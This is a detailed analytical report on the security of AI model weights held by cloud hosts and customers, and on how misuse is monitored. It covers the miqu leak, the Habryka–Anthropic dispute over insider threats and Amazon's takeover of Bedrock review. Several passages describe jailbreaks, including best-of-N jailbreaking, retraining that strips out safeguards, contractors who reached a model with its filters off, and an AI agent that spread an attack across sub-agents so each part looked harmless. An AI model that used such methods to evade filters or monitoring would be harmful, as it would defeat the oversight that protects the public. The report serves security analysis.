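Mistral can update its terms with 30 days' notice. If a change seriously harms a direct customer, the customer can object and keep the old terms for 12 months or until its current subscription term ends, whichever comes first. While on the old terms, it cannot use new features or products. These clauses do not guarantee model updates, so a customer may have to negotiate for new versions and install them itself.

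A customer can also lose its licence through no fault of its own. The May terms end automatically if the contract between Mistral and the cloud company or reseller ends, even when the model runs on the customer's own machines. The customer then has seven days to delete the model.

### Retraining by customers

Customers with a licensed copy of the weights can retrain the model themselves, while customers with a sealed model can retrain it only if the developer has built this into the software. NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3 Overview* advertised "full model customization". For example, an insurer could train the model on years of its own letters to customers until it could write in the company's style and describe its products, without sending any of them to Mistral.

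Under the May terms, Mistral still owns the model, and the customer owns whatever it develops to customise it. When the licence ends, the customer must also destroy the customised version. The insurer would keep its letters and whatever it had learned about training, but it would have to start again with another model. Leaving Mistral is therefore expensive, even though the customer has the model on its own machines.

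Customers can also train away the model's safeguards. Researchers have done this cheaply with open-weight models, and the same methods should work on a licensed copy. The May terms forbid customers from bypassing security or moderation mechanisms, which arguably covers this kind of retraining, but the terms let customers turn off output filters if they take responsibility for the results. Mistral's *Usage Policy* (2025), which bans uses such as weapons development and fraud, does not apply to models on a customer's own infrastructure, so the law limits these customers more than Mistral does.

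Some responsibility moves to the customer along with the weights. Mistral's *Additional Terms* (2025) state that when a customer makes a product by modifying a Mistral model, Mistral is not that product's legal provider under AI laws such as the EU's AI Act. For models that Mistral classes as posing "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable general-purpose models, customers must help with safety measures and report serious incidents to Mistral within 48 hours. Mistral depends on customers to notice such incidents because it cannot see what a self-hosted model is doing.

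### The miqu leak

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and somebody linked to them on the message board 4chan the same day. The model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and some people guessed that its name stood for "Mistral quantised". Quantising a model means storing each weight with fewer digits so that it needs less memory, usually with a small loss of quality.

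The leaked model came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 on one benchmark, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, in most early tests by users.

A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. He described it as a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained it from Llama 2, Meta's open model, to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Mensch added that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so the company may not have guarded it carefully.

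Mistral apparently did not try to get the files removed. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". When a user asked for the model's removal in *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion there, others replied that they would upload it again or share it directly between users' computers by torrent. Somebody had already converted the files back to an unquantised format, which is easier to train further. A machine learning scientist quoted by VentureBeat expected improved versions "pretty soon".

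Mensch did not say how Mistral had identified the source, but the watermark may have helped. If so, it worked as intended, but only after the model was public. The customer may have meant to honor the contract, but one employee broke it. The model would have fit on a USB stick, since the 70 billion parameters indicated by "70b" in its name would take up roughly 35 gigabytes at about half a byte each.

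The leak seems to have done Mistral little harm. The model was old, and the company was already giving away other models. A leak of a leading closed model would be much more serious. It is hard to estimate from this case how common such leaks are, because Miqu Dev published the files, but someone who sold a copy privately would have good reason to keep quiet.

### Mistral's move to open weights

Mistral no longer keeps its main models closed. In April 2026 it published the weights of Medium 3.5, which has 128 billion parameters and, like Medium 3, can run on four GPUs. heise online's *Mistral AI* reported that Mistral aimed it at customers who care more about European data sovereignty, low costs and self-hosting than about benchmark scores. Mistral deprecated Medium 3 on 22 May, which means it advises against using the model for new projects. Companies with a copy may still be running it.

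In October Mistral did the same with its flagship, Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters. It first offered the model only through a preview API. After three more weeks of training, it published the weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The licence is free unless the user sells hosting of the model (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*), so Mistral still restricts companies that might compete with its own hosting service.

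Mistral's document reader is the clearest remaining example of a closed model that customers can host themselves. *OCR 4*, Mistral's June 2026 product announcement, describes a small model that reads scanned pages in 170 languages and turns them into structured text. The model runs in a single container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs. Companies can use it through an API, but only enterprise customers can get "self-managed deployment", and they have to contact Mistral for it.

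Mistral's product list, *Models*, labels the newer OCR 4.1 "Premier", a label Medium 3 also had. The coding models Codestral and Codestral Embed and a speech transcription model also have this label, but the list does not mention whether customers can host these models themselves. Mistral's *Deployment* guide directs customers who want its commercial models to cloud companies or to Mistral's own computing service. Self-hosting therefore seems to require negotiation.

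Competition probably explains much of this change. Several Chinese developers publish strong models for free, and Cornelißen ranks Large 4 behind the best of them, although Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding. Mistral now offers models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek alongside its own, according to its *Models Overview*. It would be difficult to charge for a closed general-purpose model no better than a free one. A specialised document reader can still be worth paying for, and a stolen copy would be much less dangerous than a stolen frontier model.

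### Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the US government's nuclear weapons laboratories, runs an OpenAI model on its Venado supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) announced the agreement, under which OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install o1 or another of its reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

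Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported in August that its Venado computer was running o3, then one of OpenAI's newest reasoning models. The laboratory had moved the computer to a classified network earlier that year. Its researchers share Venado with colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, and use it to study subjects such as plutonium ageing and protection against biological threats.

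Venado needs a working copy of o3's weights to run the model, but neither organisation mentioned the weights in its announcement. They did not say whether the laboratory's administrators can read the weights, whether the laboratory may retrain the model, or what happens to the copy when the agreement ends. OpenAI said that its researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety. It also promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in the nuclear security work, but did not say who would carry it out. Venado could therefore be either a sealed deployment or a licensed one.

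Even if the laboratory can read the weights, a leak like miqu is less likely there than at an ordinary company. Its staff need clearances for classified work, and moving any file off a classified network is difficult and can be a serious crime. But foreign intelligence services have more reason to target a nuclear laboratory than a typical company. The announced model is also far behind OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, though Los Alamos may have installed a newer one since.

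### Apple

Apple plans to use models based on Google's Gemini for its assistant, Siri, and to run them on its own private servers. These servers belong to Private Cloud Compute, which Apple designed so that nobody, including its own staff, can read users' requests. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), a Google Cloud announcement from June, described how the two companies were extending the system to Google's data centres. The extension uses confidential computing on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, a Google security chip, and jointly developed open-source software for managing the machines.

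These measures protect Apple users' data, but they do not show whether Apple can read the weights of a Gemini model. Lugani and Narjala do not mention Siri or Gemini-based models, and neither Apple nor Google appears to have published the terms on which Apple receives these models.

"Based on Gemini" could describe several arrangements. Google may have given Apple the weights of a Gemini model to retrain, which would make Apple the most prominent customer to hold a copy of a leading closed model. Google may instead have trained a model to Apple's specifications and delivered it in a form that Apple can run but not read. Apple could also have trained its own models on Gemini's outputs, which would not require Gemini's weights.

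If Apple does have the weights, Google could end up hosting a retrained version of its own model in its own data centres and may not be able to inspect it, because confidential computing blocks access even by the machines' owner.

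## Could a partner or its staff take the weights, and do the developers' safety rules cover it?

Cloud companies that run Claude or GPT hold copies of the weights, and a developer that rents machines also puts a copy in another company's building. The host's staff or managers could try to take that copy, and outsiders could try to reach it through the host. No such theft is on public record. The developers' published safety rules cover theft by outsiders at length and theft by the host much less. The most detailed public argument about this concerned Anthropic's policy, and it ended without agreement.

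### Who could take the weights

An outside attacker has to break in first. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the routes that worried Anthropic, including hacking an employee's laptop, exploiting a badly configured server, planting malicious code in software the company uses and attacking its cloud providers. Someone who broke into Amazon's systems might reach Claude's weights without breaking into Anthropic's.

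An employee of the host starts with much more access than an outsider. An engineer who maintains the software that loads models onto servers might be able to copy one, and a technician can physically reach the machines. But an employee acting alone has to get past colleagues, access logs and technical locks like Amazon's on Mantle. The weights are also awkward to steal because of their size, which Anthropic describes as multi-terabyte for its own models, and a thief needs expensive servers to run them or a buyer who has some.

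An employee who works for a foreign intelligence service may have the same access and much more help. The service can supply attack tools that nobody has seen before, wait years for a good moment, and run the stolen model in its own data centres. It can also threaten or blackmail someone who would not otherwise steal anything.

The host's executives could also order the theft. Internal controls would then offer little protection, because the executives could waive approvals and have logs altered. They have a competitive motive, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own models, as does SpaceXAI, which rents chips to Anthropic. But the theft would be a crime against a customer, and Amazon and Google would be stealing from a company they partly own. Microsoft has little reason to steal the weights of OpenAI's commercial models because its licence already covers them, though it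 could misuse a copy.

Besides the ordinary commercial clouds, Anthropic has a model on clouds that serve people with security clearances. Its February 2026 Risk Report, a periodic review of the dangers its models pose, lists Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds.

### RAND's five levels

Security specialists usually rate the protection of weights on RAND's 2024 scale. Each security level (SL) describes the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop:

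- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once;
- SL3: organised cybercrime groups and insiders;
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state hacking agencies;
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies.

A dishonest technician at a cloud company falls under SL3. The company itself is harder to classify, because the levels mostly rise with the attacker's money and skill. A large cloud company has plenty of both, and it already owns the building where the weights are kept.

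Developers have since built the levels into their own policies. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework for severe risks ties its security recommendations to them. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone.

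Anthropic also added an exception for developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, who would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. Under such a regime, which does not exist yet, Google could hold Claude's weights as a cloud host without Anthropic having to defend them against Google.

### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-2 is the baseline, and ASL-3 is for models that might help people with basic scientific training make biological, chemical or similar weapons. Claude Opus 4, launched in May 2025, was the first model under ASL-3. Anthropic had not established that the model needed ASL-3 but could not rule it out.

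The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company introduced more than 100 new controls to meet it. By then 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs.

The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the file is so large, a low limit makes it slow to steal. A two-terabyte model would take about half an hour to copy out at a gigabyte per second but 23 days at a megabyte per second, which would give security staff a good chance of noticing. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it expected to tighten them over time.

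Another control requires an employee who needs the weights to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval. The permission expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one employee's account therefore does not get the weights straight away.

These controls work on systems that Anthropic runs, but on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon has to provide the protection. Anthropic said it required partners to have equivalent controls, including access approval for model deployments, audit logs, code review by more than one person and protection against insider threats. The published list did not include limits on outbound traffic, though the list may be incomplete.

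On 14 May, days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the standard. According to Anthropic's (2026) record of changes to the policy, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated insider". The new footnote defined a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them.

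The table shows the scope after that change. The disagreement described below is largely about the right-hand column, which lists people at a cloud host who might fit each description.

| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3? | Who this might be at a cloud host |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals, hacktivists, terrorist groups | Yes | Nobody; they attack from outside |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes | Possibly a team acting on executives' orders |
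| States using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes | Nobody; they attack from outside |
| States that target Anthropic specifically | No | An employee whom a state has recruited |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and new attack methods | No | Possibly the host itself |
| Insiders without access to systems that process weights | Yes | An engineer on an unrelated product |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | No | An engineer who runs the model servers; possibly a data centre manager |

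Anthropic's reason for the change was that ASL-3 mainly concerns large numbers of people getting an unguarded model that could help them build weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get past a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought the "relatively small number of employees" capable of stealing the weights did not change the risk much. This is reasonable if the thief keeps the weights, but less so if the thief publishes them, since one insider could then give everyone an unguarded model.

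### Habryka's argument

On the day in November 2025 when Claude joined Microsoft's Foundry catalogue, Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, published a post titled *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy). He had sent Anthropic roughly the same text one or two months earlier. It makes four claims:

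1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at the companies that host its models.
2. Claude is available in many Amazon and Google regions, and now through Microsoft, so its weights must be in many ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved it, an espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could also change access logs, or redirect a new copy of Claude to a machine of its choosing.
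4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka based the last claim partly on Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs on confidential computing. He took its recommendations as a sign that most data centres did not yet follow them.

He also argued that the exceptions did not apply. "Insiders" naturally means people who work for Anthropic, he said, so a cloud company's staff are outsiders. He thought the exception for about ten very capable groups did not fit either, because the host would not need new attack methods. He added that if Amazon and Google were on that list, too many other organisations would belong there for it to stay at ten.

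Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He gave about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth attempting within the next year, and about a 50 percent chance that at least one had a team capable of it. He was also not sure that better security at Anthropic would be good for the world. He was bothered that the company had made a specific promise and, in his view, was not keeping it.

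Parts of his second claim were too strong. Anthropic still ran Claude on Foundry on its own infrastructure at the time, so the announcement wasn't evidence that Microsoft's data centres held the weights. Not every cloud region that offers Claude needs a copy either, since some only pass requests on to other regions. But several regions can process requests locally, so there must be copies in at least several places.

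### The replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the clouds, without exception. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether he was confident that none of the cloud companies could extract the weights even if their executives wanted to. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the 14 May change dealt with the concern, and added comments off the record.

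Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the threat was out of scope, but said this was a separate point from Clinton's. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, and thought executives were unlikely to approve this at the level of AI capability at the time. He understood "insider" to include people at partner companies, and thought the definition used by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, supported him. His main worry at that level of capability was individuals and small terrorist groups, and he did not think a cloud company's executives added much to that risk.

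Habryka answered that this reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed the estimate because he did not believe thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the footnote referred to access to systems that process the weights, which a data centre manager has, rather than authorised access to the weights themselves.

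Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights and didn't know why the footnote used different words. If a data centre manager without authorised access was not a sophisticated insider, Anthropic had promised to be protected against that manager. Karnofsky accepted this in his last substantive reply. He said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against partner employees with physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. He added that the decision was not his and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security.

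Habryka thanked him for the clarification but thought the claim was probably false, and neither persuaded the other. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to be clearer.

Another commenter argued that someone near a server cannot necessarily read what is on it. Amazon's Nitro system, which underlies its cloud servers, gives no employee a way in, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps when it reviewed the design. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. The academic attacks on protected chips in autumn 2025 partly support him, although the researchers did not attack a cloud company's production servers.

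Another commenter worried about the exception for insiders itself. Criminals often get in by taking over an insider's account, so the commenter doubted that a standard that does not protect against insiders could protect against those criminals.

### Which points depend on wording and which on facts

Suppose a manager at one of Google's data centres, on orders from superiors, takes a team to the machines that run Claude to steal the weights. If the manager counts as a sophisticated insider, Anthropic's security promise does not cover the theft, so Anthropic has kept its promise however easy the theft would be. Otherwise, whether it has kept its promise depends on whether the machines' security would stop the team.

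The answer depends on who counts as an insider under the wording, whether "access" means standing next to a machine or having permission to read the weights, and whether a host acting on its executives' orders counts as a corporate espionage team. Habryka's reading seems better on most of these points. Anthropic justified the exception by saying it affected few employees, which is hard to reconcile with a category that includes the managers of three large cloud companies. The requirement that partners protect against "insider threats" is some evidence for the other side, because it shows that Anthropic did think of partners' employees as insiders of a kind.

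Outsiders do not know whether Amazon and Google decrypt Claude's weights only in protected memory, how many of their employees could read them, or whether Anthropic can check the access logs itself. Habryka had no direct evidence on any of this and inferred what a team could do from how data centres usually work. Clinton may well have had good evidence that the machines would protect the weights, but he could not share it. The post therefore shows that Anthropic had made a promise that nobody outside the company and its partners could check, but it does not prove a breach.

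The entrepreneur Max Hodak told Habryka on X that Microsoft would lose far more if it were caught taking the weights than it could gain from them. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose staff cheated on emissions tests for what he thought was a smaller reward. Hodak's point seems stronger for now, because a cloud company would have to hide the theft from its own engineers, who would notice an unfamiliar model or an unexplained improvement in their own. But the temptation grows with the value of the models, which has risen quickly since 2025.

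### What the rules say now

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, three months after the exchange, but this did not settle the argument. Version 2.2, from May 2025, required Anthropic to document how models on a partner's systems would meet the standard. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, has no clause about copies held by partners. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but does not repeat the old list of attackers. A designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

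Anthropic moved the details to its Risk Reports. In February it still said that it aimed to protect ASL-3 weights against corporate espionage, but not against insiders with persistent access to systems that process weights. It did not say whose employees count as insiders, and it again defined the exception by access to the systems, the wording Karnofsky had been unable to explain. Anthropic must report noteworthy departures from the practices it describes in these reports, but a reader still can't tell whether it counts a Google executive among the threats it aims to protect against.

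The February report also lists ten controls, including the limits on outbound traffic and approval by a second person. Others bar anyone from saving the weights to storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter and require users of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. Anthropic did not say which of the ten apply on systems that Amazon or Google operates.

In August Anthropic was more open about the limits of these protections. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods. It expected the problem to get worse, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security is uneven. It also expected theft to become more attractive as it closed the easier ways of misusing or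 copying Claude. Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which.

The report also disclosed Model 2, the internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called it probably the world's best model and objected that a company holding it still treated state attackers as out of scope. Anthropic has no reason to put a model it does not sell in a partner's catalogue, which removes some of the risk. But Anthropic rents most of its computers, so the model may still run on another company's hardware. The company has started research on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers, but that work is meant for later security.

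OpenAI and Google have also published frameworks with security requirements for their most capable models, but neither company appears to have published a rule on copies held by partners. Google has less need of a rule for cloud hosts because it runs Gemini on its own cloud. Its exposed copies are the sealed ones on customers' premises. OpenAI has more need of a rule because Amazon and Microsoft both run its models. The public summaries of its contract with Microsoft describe what Microsoft may use but don't cover how Microsoft must protect it.

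### The Mythos contractor incident

In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at partner companies that label its data had been using Claude Mythos Preview, then one of its most capable models, without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account in the August Risk Report. A few contractors exploited a weakness in a data-collection platform to get an API key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block requests about biological weapons.

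Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of hearing about it and closed the route the same day. It reported that nobody had obtained weights or customer data or breached its main networks. It reviewed the logs and judged the risk from biological misuse to be low. Zvi agreed and was more worried that someone might have used the access for distillation.

The contractors could send requests to the model but never had its weights. Anthropic could therefore end their access by closing the route they used, and could read their requests, neither of which it could do after a theft of the weights.

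The incident is still a warning about partners. Anthropic had chosen the labelling companies, and those companies had vetted the contractors. In the same report, Anthropic admitted that many of its vendors could not have screened out people seeking help with known biological weapons. Cloud companies probably vet their engineers much more carefully. But Anthropic was not the one that found the misuse, even though the requests went to its own models. Anthropic would have even less chance of noticing if somebody copied the weights inside a partner's data centre.

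### No known theft from a cloud host

There is no public report of anyone stealing a closed model's weights from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or another cloud host. The known leaks, such as those of Mistral's miqu model and the image generator Stable Diffusion, came from elsewhere.

This record is some evidence that the clouds' defences work against ordinary criminals, who would probably have tried to sell a stolen model or demanded a ransom. It is much weaker evidence that they work against states and rival companies. A foreign intelligence service with a copy of Claude would have no reason to reveal it, and a competitor could study how the model works without ever running it for customers. The host might not detect the copying, and the contracts that decide whether it would have to tell the developer are not public.

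## Who watches for misuse when the developer does not run the model?

The company that runs a model usually watches how customers use it. Amazon does this for Claude on Bedrock, Microsoft does it for OpenAI's models on Azure, and Anthropic does it for the services it operates itself. Only the customer can watch a model on an air-gapped machine. In June 2026 Anthropic required Bedrock customers of its most capable models to let it see their prompts, but by September Amazon had taken over the monitoring.

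### Filters and stored traffic

One way operators look for misuse is to filter each request as it comes in, and often the answer as well. On Claude Fable 5, filters called classifiers look for dangerous requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the customer pays the lower Opus price, according to AWS. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's estimate that this happens in under 5 percent of sessions.

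The second is a review of stored traffic. The operator keeps prompts and answers for some time, and software searches them for patterns that no single request would reveal. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A filter that checks each request separately treats the 300th attempt like the first, but a search of the stored requests can show that one account has asked for nearly the same thing 300 times.

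Larger operations are also easier to see this way. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations from Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent gave parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next. Each part might have looked harmless by itself.

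Filters are easier to move to a partner's cloud than reviews are. A filter needs only the current request, so the partner can run it next to the model. In June, the Bedrock documentation already covered requests that a safety classifier declined. A review needs somebody to store customers' confidential data for weeks and somebody to read the suspicious parts. The dispute over Bedrock was about who should do those two jobs.

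### Bedrock from June to November 2026

Before June, Claude prompts on Bedrock did not reach Anthropic. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, this guarantee got Bedrock through many companies' legal and security reviews.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It classed both as Covered Models, its term for models capable enough to need extra safeguards, and required all prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days on every platform. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* listed only one permitted data setting for both models on Bedrock, "provider_data_share", which let Amazon pass prompts and answers to Anthropic. Customers who refused it could not use the models. AWS warned in its launch post that after opting in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

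Anthropic's support page differed from Amazon's account, stating that retained data from Bedrock "stays in AWS". The security company Securosis suggested that both could be true if the data sat in Amazon's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. Amazon's contract fits Amazon's account better, because Amazon asked customers in it to consent to the "transfer" of their content to Anthropic. Either way, Anthropic had permission to see the prompts.

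Customers had the models for only three days before a US export control directive interrupted access. Anthropic's rule still applied when access resumed in July. *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock*, published on 5 July by Classmethod, a Japanese reseller of Claude, reported switching on data sharing to reach Fable 5 through Bedrock's newer entry point.

The rule changed on 1 September, when Fable 5.1 launched. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, found that the clause about transferring content to Anthropic was in Amazon's service terms of 20 August but not in those of 1 September. According to AWS's launch post for Fable 5.1, a new setting called "aws_review" replaced data sharing. Amazon now keeps the traffic, and its own staff do the human review that Anthropic requires. The old setting still exists so that customers who chose it don't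 have to change anything, but Amazon calls it "legacy" and no longer shares anything under it.

Neither company seems to have explained why Amazon took over the review. Customer complaints are the most likely reason. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes Anthropic as taking "steps towards addressing the feedback" it had received on price, data retention and safeguards. Popular AI's *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters report, from 20 August, that Anthropic planned to let businesses hold the required data in their own cloud.

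The September rules also apply to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic classed as a Covered Model on 9 November. A customer must choose "aws_review" before sending the first request. Amazon then keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, in the region where it processed them, and does not share them with Anthropic. Amazon's documentation is less clear about how much its staff may read. The current version of AWS's *Data retention* allows review of any request to these models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in a version that predates Fable 5.2, limits human review to traffic a classifier has flagged.

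The setting only permits retention, and whether it happens depends on each model's rules. Opus 4.8's rules allow zero data retention, so Amazon does not keep its traffic even in an account set to "aws_review". For a model like that, Amazon has no stored prompts to search and must rely mostly on the filters to catch misuse.

When Anthropic accepted the new arrangement, it gave up the ability to read conversations on Bedrock. If somebody there finds a new way past the filters, Anthropic has to rely on Amazon to notice and pass on a description of how it worked. It is unclear whether Amazon has agreed to do that.

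### Objections to the June rule

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, published the most detailed criticism. He argued that companies used Bedrock because it was a neutral intermediary between them and the developers, and that without that neutrality it was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". He accepted that the retention rule was Anthropic's but blamed Amazon for how it was introduced.

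Amazon gave security teams no notice. Anyone with the right key could turn on data sharing for a whole account with one command. Many companies' monitoring tools would have missed the change because Bedrock's newer entry point records its events under a different name from the rest of Bedrock. Amazon lets a company block data sharing for all its accounts, but according to Farris it published the instructions only after the launch announcement. This part of the criticism is hard to answer because Amazon could have published the controls weeks before the models.

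Farris also pointed out that Anthropic became a sub-processor, a company that handles data on behalf of the customer's main supplier. Under European data protection law, a customer may then have to amend contracts, update its published list of suppliers and reconsider its legal basis for each use. InfoQ quoted a German Reddit user who said the rule would be "a deal breaker". Another commenter worked with health data. US law requires a special contract with any company that receives such data, and the commenter had one with Amazon but not with Anthropic.

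Some critics worried about government access to the data. Farris noted that authorities could use the CLOUD Act to obtain data held by Anthropic, and Forrester wrote that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become adjacent concepts. The law already applied to Amazon, but when a second company has access to the data, authorities can request it from either one.

Other people suspected that Anthropic wanted the data to train its models. One Reddit commenter thought this confused keeping prompts for a month to look for misuse with training on them. Anthropic denied the suspicion in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from 1 September, writing that it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never would.

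Anthropic made the rule because the worst misuse can stretch over many sessions and accounts, so software has to compare requests made days apart. It also wanted to catch thieves using a business customer's stolen login, who are hard to spot without a record of the customer's normal behavior. By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read a stored conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can open one, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

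According to Anthropic, most of the businesses it consulted understood why it wanted the data, but many in regulated industries could not easily agree to share it. Adding a supplier that holds sensitive data meant notifying all their customers and changing contracts. Strict rules also limit who may see some of their information, such as privileged legal documents and drug safety reports. These companies wanted their own trained staff to do any human review.

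Anthropic's argument for storing traffic seems sound, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic must store the traffic itself. By September, the company had accepted that Amazon could store it.

### Exemptions and storage by the customer

Anthropic's longer-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it announced on the day Amazon changed its terms. The customer keeps the prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, and nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read them. Automated systems search a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen logins. If they find any, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. It doesn't include the prompts or answers, so the team looks those up in its own storage.

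Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that customers could now keep the data on their own servers. EFS is still in public beta and is not yet available on Microsoft Foundry. On Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the monitoring, and the data stays in its environment. Anthropic runs the monitoring on Claude Platform and Claude Platform on AWS. EFS is free, but customers pay for the storage. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

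Large companies seem pleased with this. Anthropic says it worked with more than 100 customers on the design, including every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at Wells Fargo: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection".

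Popular AI was more critical, because a compulsory copy of the data still exists. Keeping that copy in its own storage may matter little to a law firm worried that a court could order it to hand over its logs.

EFS should work well when the customer is honest and the misuse comes from a dishonest employee, a thief with a stolen login or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. It would work badly if the customer were the attacker, since the alert would go to the people it was about. It is unclear whether the operator is also notified. Anthropic offers EFS only to eligible customers, and it names mostly banks, payment companies and large software firms. Much of the safety therefore depends on choosing those customers well.

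Until EFS is ready for them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal work. On Bedrock, this exemption for Fable 5 and 5.1 lasts until 31 December 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends it to Fable 5.2 without an end date and lets Anthropic withdraw it, for example after misuse. The real-time filters still apply to these customers.

This leaves a gap. Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule because filters alone could not catch some attacks, and these customers now have only filters on its most capable public models. The gap is probably small, because the customers are well known and have their own security teams. But stolen logins were one of Anthropic's main worries, and a well-known bank is an attractive target for login thieves.

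Anthropic presumably also still has some say over exemptions on Bedrock, a service it does not run. In October, AWS told Bedrock customers to ask their Anthropic representative about zero data retention for Claude. By late November, it was telling them to ask Amazon, though Amazon still assesses each account "in coordination with the model provider".

### Microsoft's monitoring of OpenAI's models

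On Azure, Microsoft's filters check prompts and answers in real time against thresholds that can depend on the customer's configuration. A separate system looks for signs of repeated abuse. If it finds any, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. An AI model usually reviews the sample first, without storing it. People get involved only if necessary.

Microsoft's human reviewers are authorised employees who can open only data that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. They must look up individual requests by number from secure computers, with a manager's approval each time. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. Microsoft stores the data for human review in the same geography as the customer's resource and keeps each customer's data separate, but its description of the system does not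 specify how many days it keeps the data.

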